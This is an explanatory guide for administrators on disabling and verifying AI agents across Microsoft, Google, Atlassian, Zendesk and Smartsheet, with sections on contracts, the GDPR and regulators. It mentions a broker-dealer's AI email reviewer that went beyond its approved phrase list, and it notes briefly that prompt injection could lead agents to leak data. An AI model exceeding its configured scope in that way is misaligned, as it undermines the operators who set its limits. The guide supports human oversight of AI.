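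Once the setting is on, agents can request permission to read and change files in six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. By default, recent preview versions prompt the user before granting access, and the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. An agent can also open any folder shared by all users of the computer and any program installed for all of them. Microsoft warns that a prompt injection could lead an agent to leak data or install malware.

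Companies can make this decision centrally instead of on each computer. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced policies for the agent workspace and for agent connectors, which are MCP servers that link agents to Windows programs and tools. Administrators could easily misread the policy names and enable features they meant to disable. Setting DisableAgentWorkspaces to 1 forces the workspaces on, 2 forces them off, and 0, the default, leaves the choice to the user. DisableAgentConnectors and DisableRemoteAgentConnectors work the same way. However, setting DisableClickToDo to 1 turns off Click to Do, which suggests actions for whatever is on the screen.

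In April 2026, Microsoft still listed the three agent policies as working only in preview versions of Windows, and only in editions such as Enterprise and Education. Companies on Windows Pro, which many small businesses use, could not apply them. Their best alternative is to give staff accounts without administrator rights, which cannot turn the setting on.

Windows is also getting agents on its taskbar, where users will be able to start Researcher and watch its progress. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 taskbar agents* (2026) reported in April that the feature was optional and would not turn on automatically. People who have removed the Copilot apps will not get it.

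The most complete opt-out in Windows is for Recall, which is not an agent. Recall saves pictures of the screen so that users can search for things they saw earlier. On computers that an organisation manages, it is off by default and staff cannot turn it on themselves. If an administrator disables the AllowRecallEnablement policy, Windows removes the component and deletes any saved pictures after a restart. This is a degree 4 opt-out that also deletes existing data, which even degree 5 does not guarantee. Microsoft can offer this because both the program and the data are on the organisation's own computers.

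### Google Workspace: three switches and a list

Gemini Enterprise is Google's product for running AI agents at work, separate from the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs. By default, Google Workspace users can use its agents, and the agents can request access to any Workspace data. An administrator can change this in Google's admin console, under Agents > Settings, by choosing "Don't allow agent access". Staff then cannot use the agents and the agents cannot reach the company's data, so this setting combines degrees 2 and 3.

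The result depends on two other settings, one that turns the whole Gemini Enterprise service on or off and one that determines whether it can use Workspace data. The table, based on Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, shows how the settings combine.

| Service | Workspace data access | Agents | What staff get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Either | Either | No Gemini Enterprise and no agents |
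| On | On | Not allowed | No agents, but other Gemini Enterprise features still work and can read Workspace data |
| On | Off | Allowed | Agents and other features, none of which can read Workspace data |
| On | On | Allowed | Agents that can request any Workspace data |

Turning off data access while allowing agents is an unusually clear case of degree 3. For example, staff could have an agent research a market on the web but not search the company's email. The administrator has to turn off data access for both the Business and Enterprise editions.

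Administrators can also permit individual agents from a list, and that permission overrides the general setting. This lets a company refuse agents in general but keep one it has checked. However, an agent may still be running when the general setting is "Don't allow agent access". If an administrator permits an invoicing agent for a trial in March and a colleague turns agents off for everyone in June, the invoicing agent keeps working until someone removes its permission. Turning off the service avoids this problem but also removes every other Gemini Enterprise feature.

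Separate switches still control whether Google's Gemini can use Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive as sources. They are on by default. Individual users have no setting of their own, but an administrator can turn off a source for the whole company, a department or a group.

### Atlassian: parts that stay on

Atlassian sells Jira, which tracks projects, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. Its AI system, Rovo, includes a search tool, a chat assistant, agents that carry out tasks in these products, and Studio, where staff can build their own agents.

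In *I want to deactivate AI features*, Shanmugam (2025) asked on Atlassian's customer forum how to turn off AI for a whole organisation. Prachi Bolar of Atlassian replied in July 2025 that administrators deactivate it one app at a time. This turns off all current and future AI features in that app, but anything the AI has already written stays. Rovo's agents and chat turn off only when the organisation has deactivated AI in every app, while Rovo Search and Studio stay on regardless.

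A company with five Atlassian apps that deactivates AI in four would therefore still have Rovo's agents. Deactivating AI in all five may not keep the agents off permanently. In September 2025, another customer warned in the same discussion that Atlassian sometimes adds new AI apps, even for companies that have disabled all the existing ones. If a new app arrives with AI active, the company no longer has AI deactivated in every app, and the agents could come back.

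For agents and chat, this is degree 2, with an awkward condition. Search and Studio had no opt-out. Studio matters more to a company that wants no agents, because it is for making them, while Search only finds and summarises information. Atlassian may have changed these rules since 2025. An administrator who has deactivated AI everywhere can check this by signing in as an ordinary user and seeing whether Search and Studio still open.

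### Zendesk's form and Smartsheet's switches

Zendesk makes customer service software. In April 2026, it was about to turn on Copilot Ticket Summaries, an assistant feature that summarises customer requests, for companies that had not bought it. In the forum thread *Stop switching AI features on without us asking (Copilot Ticket Summaries)* (2026), one Zendesk customer objected that their company had already tried the feature and decided against it. To refuse it again, they had to submit a form outside the product.

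Another customer could not open the form at work because their company's web filter, a security measure, blocks cloud storage sites. Some companies would refuse the feature for security reasons, but this filter made refusing it harder, because the customer had to email the link to a personal account and fill in the form from there.

The complaints come from three customers, and Zendesk did not reply in the thread. One of them said that the form had been available for several weeks and that Zendesk had announced the feature two or three times, so companies could refuse in advance. A form is still a weak opt-out, because an administrator can see at once that a setting has changed but has to wait for the vendor to act on a form. This is a nuisance when the feature only summarises tickets, but it would be a good reason not to buy the product if the feature were an agent that could reply to customers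 or issue refunds.

In June 2026, Smartsheet, which makes software for planning work, gave administrators a panel with an on/off switch for each AI capability (*Admin Center on/off Switches for AI Capabilities*, 2026). A company can, for example, keep a feature that drafts formulas and turn off one that changes records. The panel is available to customers in Smartsheet's commercial US, EU and Australian regions, on plans from Pro upwards.

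Smartsheet's panel is better than a form in almost every way, but its separate switches may not cover future features. With Atlassian's cruder control, deactivating AI in Jira also covers features that have not been released yet. Smartsheet promises switches for the capabilities that are available and does not commit to keeping new ones off. Until it does, administrators should check the panel after each major update.

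### Defaults, switches and what remains

The degrees in this table are the most that each switch achieves when an administrator uses it correctly.

| Product | Default | Switch | What remains | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 agents in general | On for all users | User access: "No users" | Researcher and Analyst, for licence holders; built-in Teams agents have their own page | 2 |
| Researcher and Analyst | On for licence holders | Block each in the agent inventory | Copilot Chat and Copilot in Office programs | 2 |
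| Built-in Teams agents | On for licensed users | Built-in Teams agents page | Copilot outside Teams | 2 |
| Copilot Cowork | Off | Leave usage-based billing off | Requests for access, once staff can see it | 2 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot app | Installs itself | Clear the automatic installation box | The web version, and Copilot in Office programs | 4 |
| Personal Copilot app on Windows | Available to personal accounts | AppLocker | The web version | 2, or 4 if also uninstalled |
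| Windows agent workspaces | Off, but a device's administrator can turn them on | DisableAgentWorkspaces set to 2 | The Copilot apps | 2 |
| Gemini Enterprise agents | Allowed | "Don't allow agent access" | Individually permitted agents, and features that are not agents | 2 and 3 |
| Rovo agents and chat | On in apps with AI active | Deactivate AI in every app | Rovo Search and Studio, as of July 2025 | 2 |
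| Zendesk ticket summaries | On unless refused | A form outside the product | Zendesk's other AI features | 2 at most |
| Smartsheet AI capabilities | Varies by capability | One switch for each | Any capability left on | 2 |

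## Testing that an agent is off and keeping it off

When an administrator disables an agent, the admin console shows that the setting has changed, but not whether the agent has stopped on every device and in every menu or will still be off after the next update. The six steps below check both, and a shared spreadsheet is enough for the records.

### Step 1: List the agents and every way to open them

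The list should start with the software the firm pays for, followed by browsers, browser extensions, phone apps and anything departments have bought themselves. Each agent or assistant needs a row for every place staff can open it.

A list with one row per product can miss places where an agent is still on. Copilot Chat needs several rows, because Microsoft says the Microsoft 365 Copilot app alone has web, desktop and mobile versions, and the chat also appears in other programs. An administrator who blocks the chat in only one of these places may record it as off while employees can still open it elsewhere, such as on a phone.

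### Step 2: Record each switch, its owner and its unconfigured state

Each row should give the exact name of the switch, the console that contains it, the person responsible for it, what happens if nobody configures it, and which devices and versions it covers. According to CloudInfra's *Configuring Copilot in Microsoft Edge via Intune*, the policy for the Copilot Chat icon needs Edge 139 or later on Windows. On a laptop with an older version, the icon could remain even if the administrator has set the policy correctly.

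Some features have no switch of their own. In April 2026, Google began adding "skills" to Chrome, which turn a user's AI prompts into one-click tools. Google's *Turn your AI prompts into one-click tools using skills in Chrome* (2026) says that skills are on by default for everyone who has Gemini in Chrome and have no admin control. The row for skills should therefore name the Gemini switch, which is the only way to turn them off.

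### Step 3: Set an explicit value

A feature that is off only by default can turn on later, as GitHub's unconfigured settings did in 2026, so administrators should explicitly choose "off" even where the feature already appears to be off. They should do this for Chrome's auto browse too, because Google does not list it among the features that the broader GenAiDefaultSettings policy covers.

Another setting can still override an explicit "off". A firm can configure the same Chrome policy in several places, and Google's *Understand Chrome policy management* gives their order of precedence:

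1. Platform policies, which the firm sets with a tool such as Windows Group Policy
2. Cloud policies for the computer
3. Policies for the operating system's user
4. Cloud policies for the Google account signed in to Chrome

When a Chrome policy is set in more than one place, Chrome by default applies the setting with the highest precedence and ignores the rest. If a colleague allowed auto browse through Group Policy during a trial and the administrator later turns it off for work accounts in Google's console, the console will show "off" but the agent will keep working.

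The laptop shows which value took effect. Google's *View a device's current Chrome policies* describes how to check this by opening chrome://policy, clicking "Reload policies", searching for the policy and ticking "Show policies with no value set". The page also gives the source of each value, which in this case would reveal the old Group Policy setting. Edge has a similar page at edge://policy, where an empty value means that Microsoft's default applies, according to Topedia's *How to prevent Microsoft Edge from sharing browsing history*.

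Before switching off an agent, the administrator should check what work depends on it. Robert Kirk of the consultancy InterGen Data told TechTarget about a large broker-dealer that added AI to its review of staff emails. The AI went beyond the firm's approved list of phrases and flagged millions of items. The firm shut the system down but still had to review the emails.

### Step 4: Test with an ordinary account

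After turning an agent off, an organisation should allow time for the change to take effect, which can be up to 48 hours for Google's data source switches. Someone should then sign in as an ordinary employee and try to use the agent from every place on the list, because an administrator's account may have different settings.

A test can pass even if the settings do not work, because the agent will also be missing if the test account lacks the necessary licence or the vendor has not released the agent in that country. The tester can rule this out by turning the agent on for a second account. If the agent does not work there either, the test is inconclusive.

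The tester should then try to turn the agent back on with a personal account. In Chrome, this should fail if the firm has applied the policy to enrolled browsers, because the policy then works without any sign-in, according to Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers*.

The firm cannot use the AllowBrowsingWithCopilot policy to turn off the agent in Edge profiles that use a personal Microsoft account. Microsoft says that Edge has not applied certain policies to these profiles since version 116, and its page on AllowBrowsingWithCopilot shows that this is one of them. Whether an agent appears in such a profile therefore depends on what Microsoft offers consumers. The safest remedy is to stop staff from adding personal profiles to Edge on work laptops.

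An extension can also add another company's agent, such as the one Anthropic sells access to, even when the browser's built-in agent is off. The firm can recognise this by an AI panel it did not install, and can prevent it by allowing only approved extensions.

### Step 5: Check logs and network traffic

An agent's button can disappear while related processing continues, so the button's absence doesn't confirm that the processing has stopped. For example, if staff have a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, Edge shares their browsing history with Copilot's search tool unless an administrator disables a separate policy, according to Topedia.

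Usage reports are the easiest evidence to obtain. Microsoft gives administrators counts of Copilot Chat's active users, in total and in particular applications, and of the prompts they submit. After a complete block, new activity should fall to zero. If it does not, the breakdown by application may show which entry point is still open.

Kirk also advised TechTarget's readers to check whether traffic to AI models is still leaving the company, keep a history of settings changes, and get the vendor's written confirmation for the period in question. But traffic records may show that a laptop contacted Microsoft without showing whether an agent or an ordinary document caused the contact.

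They also cannot show what a vendor does on its own servers. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that works only on the user's computer with one that makes a purchase overnight from the vendor's cloud. The user can inspect the computer to confirm that the first agent has kept no data, but has to trust the vendor about the second. In one of the paper's sample applications, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites. When the user opted out of logging, the publishers that honoured the request stopped recording the agent's visits, but the AI provider's own log hardly changed.

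### Step 6: Repeat after updates and vendor notices

Vendors merge and replace policies, so an old policy can stop working while still appearing to be set. For example, Microsoft's *Show Hubs Sidebar* notes that since Edge 141, only Microsoft365CopilotChatIconEnabled, not the sidebar policy, has controlled whether Copilot appears in the toolbar. With Edge 149 in June 2026, sidebar and extension policies also stopped affecting how Copilot Chat looks or works (Microsoft, 2026).

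Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced the same kind of change for phones. Between mid-August and late September, two older controls would stop restricting Copilot Chat in its mobile app, and affected users would "regain access" by default. Microsoft told administrators that they did not need to act, but those who wanted to keep the chat off did. Administrators who skipped notices marked "no action required" would have missed that their opt-out was ending.

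Chrome's policy page also lists deprecated and removed policies that a firm still applies, which helps the firm find such dead settings. Google advises against setting removed policies, which can cause browser errors. The person named in step 2 should read each vendor notice about the product, repeat the step 4 test after major updates, and record the date and version. A monthly test is reasonable for browsers because they change often.

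### A worked example: no agent in any browser

A firm with 1,000 staff in the US on Windows laptops wants no agent acting in any browser. It has disabled the agents in Chrome and Edge, along with Copilot Cowork's ability to browse. It has also blocked personal browser profiles, unapproved extensions and new browsers.

For the tests, the firm builds a web page with a short form and asks each agent to fill it in and submit it. The firm can then check whether a submission arrived instead of relying on the agent's report.

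| Test | Expected result | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the agent policies at chrome://policy and edge://policy on a sample of laptops | Each shows "off" as a mandatory value from the firm | An empty value leaves the vendor's default in charge; a different value means another setting has overridden the firm's |
| 2. Sign in as an ordinary, licensed employee and ask Gemini, Copilot and Cowork to submit the form | No form arrives | The policy misses this person's group, or the agent has another entry point |
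| 3. Try to add a personal account to each browser and repeat the request | The browser refuses the account | Staff can escape any policy that applies only to work accounts |
| 4. Try to install an agent extension and an agentic browser, and to open the website of an agent that runs on its vendor's servers | The firm's controls stop all three | Staff can replace the agent that the firm turned off |
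| 5. Search two weeks of usage reports and traffic logs | The testers' blocked attempts appear, and no agent activity does | Agent activity points to a missed laptop or account; if the testers' attempts are missing too, the logs are incomplete |

For test 2, the firm also needs the second account described in step 4. In Edge, the test page must be on that account's list of permitted sites, or the agent will fail there for an unrelated reason. The firm should apply that list only to this account.

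Test 4 includes a website because browser policies on a laptop do not apply to a browser that runs elsewhere. For example, an employee could start ChatGPT Agent from an ordinary web page on a laptop that passes the other tests.

If the sample in test 1 is too small, the firm can miss laptops that the policy failed to reach. Suppose there are 20 such laptops among the 1,000. If the firm checks 30 at random, it has about a 54% chance of missing all 20. If it checks 150, the chance falls to about 4%. A management tool that reports the settings of every laptop is better than either sample, and the firm can use manual checks to confirm that the tool's report is right.

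### What vendors document about their controls

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited the privacy controls that AI companies document for their assistants and agents. They chose the ten largest technology companies from three rankings and the ten most valuable AI companies from a Forbes list, then added xAI and DeepSeek because their chatbots are widely used. Four of these 22 companies had no suitable product, so the audit covered 30 products from the other 18, including Gemini in Workspace and Chrome, Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Windows, and Perplexity's Comet.

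An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, collected the products' privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, and a second AI agent checked each page. The researchers then reviewed every page and added some the model had missed. They found 788 settings and actions that let a user, administrator or developer stop or limit something. The model sorted these into 32 types, and two of the researchers judged that 24 were within the study's scope.

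The table shows how many products offered at least one control of each type. The totals vary because some types do not apply to every product. A standalone chatbot, for example, has no AI feature to turn off separately.

| Type of control | Concerns | Products offering it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn an AI feature or assistant on or off | Agent | 18 of 22 |
| Limit which apps, sites, files and networks an agent can reach | Agent | 21 of 28 |
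| Require approval before an agent acts | Agent | 19 of 28 |
| Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | Agent | 14 of 25 |
| Stop wake words and constant listening | Agent | 7 of 17 |
| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state | Agent | 11 of 28 |
| Stop unprompted suggestions and background AI | Agent | 8 of 24 |
| Turn off or limit memory | Data | 18 of 28 |
| Do not keep what the user submits | Data | 19 of 30 |
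| Opt out of model training | Data | 18 of 29 |
| Control which connectors and outside companies receive data | Data | 18 of 30 |
| Set how long the vendor keeps data | Data | 16 of 30 |
| Refuse non-essential cookies on the vendor's websites | Data | 16 of 30 |
| Limit device sensors and permissions | Data | 15 of 29 |
| Opt out of sale or sharing for advertising | Data | 14 of 29 |
| Limit logs of agent and model activity | Data | 13 of 29 |
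| Opt out of personalised advertising | Data | 10 of 23 |
| Limit usage and diagnostic data | Data | 12 of 29 |
| Turn off personalisation from other data | Data | 11 of 28 |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | Data | 7 of 29 |
| Filter or mask sensitive data | Data | 7 of 30 |
| Control public sharing of chats | Data | 7 of 30 |
| Limit capture of the screen and activity | Data | 4 of 18 |
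| Opt out of human review | Data | 6 of 30 |

The first row is limited evidence that organisations can turn agents off. A product counts if its documentation describes one switch for one AI feature, even if an agent elsewhere in the product has none. With only 22 products, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 61% to 93%. Of the 588 individual controls behind the table, 217 affect whether an AI feature is present or what it can do. The other 371 affect what happens to data, so a firm could use all of them and still have an agent that clicks buttons and sends messages.

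Kochar and colleagues recorded what companies document and did not test whether the controls work. They may have missed controls that appear only after signing in, under business contracts or outside the US. The sample leaves out Slack, Atlassian, ServiceNow and GitHub Copilot, so it covers only part of the office software that many firms use.

It reports that the default state is documented for only 40% of the settings and actions, and for 19% of opt-outs that require a request to the company. Someone filling in the "unconfigured" column in step 2 will therefore often have to check an untouched account. Labels can also mislead, since several "temporary" or "incognito" modes keep chats for a fixed period, from 24 hours for Perplexity to 30 days for Claude.

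### Finding agents that nobody approved

Switches control only the products a firm knows about. "Shadow AI" is the common name for AI tools that staff use without the IT department's knowledge or approval. The Microsoft 365 admin center has a feature for detecting these tools, under Agents > Shadow AI. It was still in preview when Microsoft (2026) last updated its guide in August 2026.

The feature relies on Microsoft's security software, Defender for Endpoint, to detect known AI programs on employees' computers. For each program, an administrator sees how many devices and users have it, and when someone first and most recently used it. If the firm also sends its internet traffic through another Microsoft service, Global Secure Access, the administrator can see how many addresses the program contacted and how much data it sent and received. This helps the administrator distinguish a program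 that someone tried once from one that moves files out of the firm every day.

Its coverage is narrow. The guide lists seven programs, including the desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude, but omits browser extensions and the agentic browsers Atlas and Comet. The only listed program Microsoft can block is OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, and it can do so only on Windows devices that a firm manages with Microsoft's Intune service. The firm also needs Microsoft's E5 licence and has to join the Frontier preview programme, so many small firms cannot use it.

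A result of zero therefore means only that Defender found none of seven programs on the computers it monitors. Firms without the feature can find some agents with an inventory of installed programs and extensions, which most device management tools provide. Neither method finds an agent on an employee's home computer.

Survey evidence suggests that firms checking for unapproved AI should expect to find some. In a February 2026 Ernst & Young poll of 500 US executives, 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, TechTarget reports. Ernst & Young sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits from a high figure, and executives can report only what they know about. The poll is reasonable evidence that approval often lags behind use, but it counted departments' projects rather than individual employees' use, so it doesn't show how many staff run unapproved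 agents.

### The European Parliament's decision

In February 2026, the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on the work devices of its members and staff. The features included writing assistants, text and web page summaries, and virtual assistants, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Most of these are assistants rather than agents, but like a firm at step 5, the Parliament could not establish what the features sent out.

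The European Parliament's IT support desk told staff in an email that some features used cloud services for tasks the device could have handled itself. It was still assessing how much data reached the providers. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* quotes the email as saying that, until this was clear, it was "safer to keep such features disabled". Officials were also concerned that providers might use the data to improve their models, and that governments outside the EU could demand it.

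The Next Web reports that the decision covered tablets and smartphones, while Computing includes laptops. The Parliament would not name the manufacturers or operating systems, so outsiders cannot check which switches it used or whether they worked. Email and calendar applications were unaffected. The Parliament also advised members to review the AI settings on their personal phones and not to let AI tools scan work emails. A policy on work devices could not have prevented such scanning on personal phones.

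Neither article mentions a leak. The Parliament turned the features off because it could not verify what they did, and it treated the measure as temporary until it could. Turning them off before checking them is sound for an institution that handles confidential drafts, since the features save only a little time and nobody can recall data once it has left.

People at the European Parliament kept using AI after the built-in features were disabled. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by July about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, were using AI every day. Committee chairs complained that members and assistants were using it to draft amendments, some of which cited laws that do not exist. The Parliament responded by building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, which gives staff approved access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and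 Mistral.

The Parliament hosts the platform itself and intends it for sensitive work. Staff can keep using commercial tools, including ChatGPT, for less sensitive material, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*. In November, officials were preparing guidelines that would forbid putting sensitive files into public tools. The Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure before it can make the guidelines binding on its members.

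## What contracts, regulators and courts add when a switch is missing

The European Parliament had the money and staff to build its own AI platform. Most organisations that cannot fully turn off an agent have five cheaper options, each with a drawback.

| Option | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate contract terms | Legal time, and perhaps part of a discount | The customer is too small to bargain, or its contract has years to run |
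| Buy a higher plan | Usually a higher price for every user | The dearer plan adds control over data but not over the agent |
| Delay updates | Later features, and sometimes later security fixes | The agent runs on the vendor's servers |
| Change supplier | Moving data, retraining staff and rebuilding connections to other software | The new supplier also turns agents on by default |
| Rely on the law | Months or years of waiting, and sometimes legal fees | The law protects only consumers or personal data, and the firm's objection concerns neither |

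Delaying updates only postpones the agent feature. A firm that does this should choose a slower update schedule that still includes security fixes, if the vendor offers one. Blocking all updates leaves known flaws open to attackers, which is usually a worse risk than the agent.

### Contract terms that would help

Four terms would deal with most of the problems that default-enabled agents cause:

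- **Notice.** The vendor tells a named person at least 60 days before it enables an agent. GitHub gave 28 days' notice of its new defaults, which is tight for a firm whose review committee meets once a month.
- **Off by default.** Every new agent stays off until an administrator accepts it. The term should also preserve earlier refusals when a preview becomes a full release or the vendor replaces a setting. Microsoft's change to the Teams agents in July 2026 shows why this matters.
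- **A right to leave.** The customer can end the contract without penalty, and get back fees it has paid in advance, if the vendor enables an agent that the customer refused or cannot turn off.
- **Written confirmation.** On request, the vendor states whether an agent processed the customer's data on the vendor's servers in a given period.

Because vendors use the word "agent" loosely, the contract should define it by what the software can do, such as send, edit, delete or buy something without a person carrying out each step. The contract should also override any terms the vendor later publishes online, or an update to those terms could undo what the vendor promised.

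Even a well-written promise may not keep an agent off. Many online services run one version for all customers, and a vendor may enable a feature for everyone by mistake. The customer could then claim compensation but would struggle to prove a loss if the agent did no visible harm. A right to end the contract doesn't require that proof, so it is the most valuable of the four terms for a customer that could realistically switch vendors.

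### Whether customers obtain such terms

Business contracts are mostly confidential, so nobody outside the vendors knows how many customers have terms like these. The public examples involve data protection rather than agents in general. For example, Google's block on Gemini in Chrome for customers with its US patient-records contract followed from a standard document, not from an AI clause those customers had negotiated.

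With a regulator's help, the European Commission obtained tighter limits on how Microsoft handles personal data. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules, partly because the contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after changes to the contract and the technical setup limited Microsoft to processing personal data on documented instructions. The case took more than four years from the start of the investigation, and few customers have the Commission's bargaining power.

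A small firm is unlikely to get all four terms. It could start by asking for the right to leave, because that costs the vendor nothing unless the vendor enables an unwanted agent. The best time to ask is before signing or renewing.

The EU's Data Act already gives cloud customers in the EU part of this right. Since September 2025, they have been able to switch provider with no more than two months' notice, normally followed by a transition of up to 30 days. From 12 January 2027, vendors may not charge for the switch itself. They may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a negotiated right to leave remains useful.

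### Control sold with a dearer plan

Some vendors provide the missing control only to customers who pay more. Make, whose software automates tasks across applications, has a page where customers can turn individual AI and trial features on or off. *Introducing Feature controls* presents these switches as a way to manage risk and follow a company's internal rules, but Make offers them only on its Enterprise plan. A small firm on a cheaper plan may have the same rules and risks.

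Atlassian divides control over data in a similar way. Its *Data contribution FAQs* confirm that on 17 August 2026 the company began using data from customers' accounts to improve its products and AI for all customers. The change covers "in-app data", which is what staff write, such as the text of a Confluence page. It also covers "metadata", which includes measurements, such as a page's complexity, and phrases common across many customers' searches and conversations with Rovo. The table is based on Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI*.

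| Customer's highest plan | Metadata | In-app data |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | On, with no opt-out | On, but an administrator can turn it off |
| Premium | On, with no opt-out | Off, but an administrator can turn it on |
| Enterprise | On, but an administrator can turn it off | Off, but an administrator can turn it on |

Atlassian removes names and email addresses and combines the data with other customers' before using it. It excludes some customers because of their compliance requirements. It gave administrators 90 days to review the settings before the change took effect, about three times as long as GitHub gave. Customers that missed the deadline can still turn off in-app data contribution where it is on. UC Today reports that Atlassian may keep contributed data for up to seven years, but removes in-app data within 30 days of an opt-out and retrains any affected models within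 90 days.

These settings do not control Rovo's agents. A Premium customer that has deactivated AI in every app still contributes metadata, so it cannot reach degree 5 on the five-degree scale (processing stopped) without buying a more expensive plan. Atlassian bases the settings on the highest active plan in a customer's account, which suggests that upgrading one app to Enterprise would make the metadata opt-out available for all of them. A firm should confirm this with Atlassian before paying. A firm with several Atlassian accounts must configure each one separately.

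Vendors can reasonably charge more for detailed controls, because rules for separate departments, channels or user groups take work to build and support, and large companies need them most. The case for charging more for a plain off switch is weak, since a firm of ten people needs one as much as a bank does. Smartsheet offers its AI switches from the Pro plan upwards, so vendors can evidently provide them without requiring an Enterprise contract.

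### Whether the GDPR requires an instruction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives business customers their best legal argument if the agent handles personal data, such as the names in an email. The GDPR calls an organisation that decides why and how to use such data a controller, and a vendor that handles the data on its behalf a processor. Under Article 28, their contract must require the processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. The UK has almost the same rule.

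Suppose a software vendor adds an agent that reads customers' emails and prepares refunds. The vendor turns it on for every firm that uses the software and announces it in a notice that nobody at one firm reads. Whether that firm has instructed the vendor to process those emails depends on what counts as an instruction.

Vendors can argue that the firm gave its instructions when it signed the contract. Microsoft's standard data protection terms, for example, treat the agreement, the product documentation and the customer's use and configuration of features as the customer's complete instructions. On this reading, an administrator who leaves a setting unchanged has accepted the default, and an employee who asks the agent to do something has given an instruction on the firm's behalf.

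The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says in its guidelines on controllers and processors that a processor must notify the controller directly of changes to its data processing terms and obtain approval. Publishing the changes on a website is not enough. But the Board lets processors decide minor technical matters, such as which software to use. And if a controller has given general permission for subcontractors, the Board accepts that the controller's silence after notice of a new subcontractor can count as consent.

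Article 28 therefore fits some default-enabled agents better than others. A newer model behind an existing feature looks like a technical matter, although a new model supplier may be a subcontractor the firm can object to. An agent that acts only when an employee asks is at least responding to a request from within the firm. An agent that starts reading mailboxes in the background, for a purpose the firm never considered, is hard to describe as following instructions. If the vendor uses personal data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use under the GDPR and needs its own legal basis.

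The GDPR also puts duties on the customer as data controller. The customer must ensure that, by default, only the personal data needed for each purpose is processed, and must assess high-risk processing before it begins. If an agent is on by default, the firm can break both rules by doing nothing. In early work on agents, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (January 2026) and Spain's data protection agency (February 2026) both treated organisations that use agents as still responsible for complying with data protection law.

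A firm without an adequate switch can send the vendor a written instruction that names the agent, tells the vendor not to process personal data with it and asks for confirmation by a set date. This costs almost nothing and creates a record for the regulator. But the GDPR does not oblige a vendor to build a switch for one customer or to keep supplying the product at the same price. If the vendor refuses, the firm may have to stop using the product to meet its own legal obligations. The GDPR also does not protect source code, product designs or other confidential material that contains no personal data.

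### The consumer cases over Copilot

Regulators in Australia and the UK have challenged how Microsoft added Copilot to subscriptions for home users. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to the Federal Court in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to its Personal and Family plans that they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for Personal plans and from A$139 to A$179 for Family plans.

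Subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan with the same features as before, no Copilot and the old price. Microsoft's two emails and blog post did not mention it, and Microsoft showed it only to people who had selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the plan deliberately to keep more people on the more expensive plans.

The ACCC is seeking penalties against Microsoft and compensation for subscribers. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot determine the benefit, it uses 30% of Microsoft's adjusted turnover during the breach in place of three times the benefit. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan. No ruling or settlement was public by early December 2026.

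The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026. A Personal plan in the UK costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. Microsoft moved customers to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out. Fines could reach 10% of global turnover, according to the law firm TLT in *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*. The CMA says in *Microsoft* (2026) that it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year.

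Neither case covers Microsoft's business subscriptions. The ACCC says so explicitly, so a company that paid more for a plan with Copilot cannot expect compensation from the Australian case. The ACCC also objects only to what Microsoft told subscribers about their options. Microsoft could have answered that objection by mentioning the Classic plan in its emails, and would still have been free to add Copilot by default and charge more for it.

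The cases may help businesses indirectly by making vendors more careful about how they describe alternatives. A small Australian firm may also have a claim of its own, because the law on unfair terms in standard contracts protects small businesses as well as consumers. The law's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that let only one side change the contract, but a court would still have to decide whether a particular term was unfair.

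### Competition law and Europe's exemption

Companies in the European Economic Area do not get the Microsoft 365 Copilot app automatically. Microsoft gave no reason for the exemption in its announcement, but the most likely reason is competition law. In September 2025, the same month Microsoft announced the automatic installation, the European Commission accepted a legally binding commitment from Microsoft to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price. That settled a long dispute over whether Microsoft had unfairly tied Teams to Office. Installing another app alongside Office could have started a similar dispute.

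Data protection law explains the exemption less well, because the UK has nearly the same rules as the EU and Microsoft did not exempt British companies. Whatever the reason, the exemption is a default that Microsoft chose, and it gives customers no enforceable right if Microsoft changes it.

British companies may eventually get more protection from the CMA's separate investigation into Microsoft's business software. Unlike the consumer cases, it covers products supplied to businesses and public bodies, including the Copilot features in Office applications, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Getting down to business*. On 16 October 2026, the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would not mean that Microsoft had broken the law but would allow the CMA to impose rules on how it competes. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027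 for the final decision.

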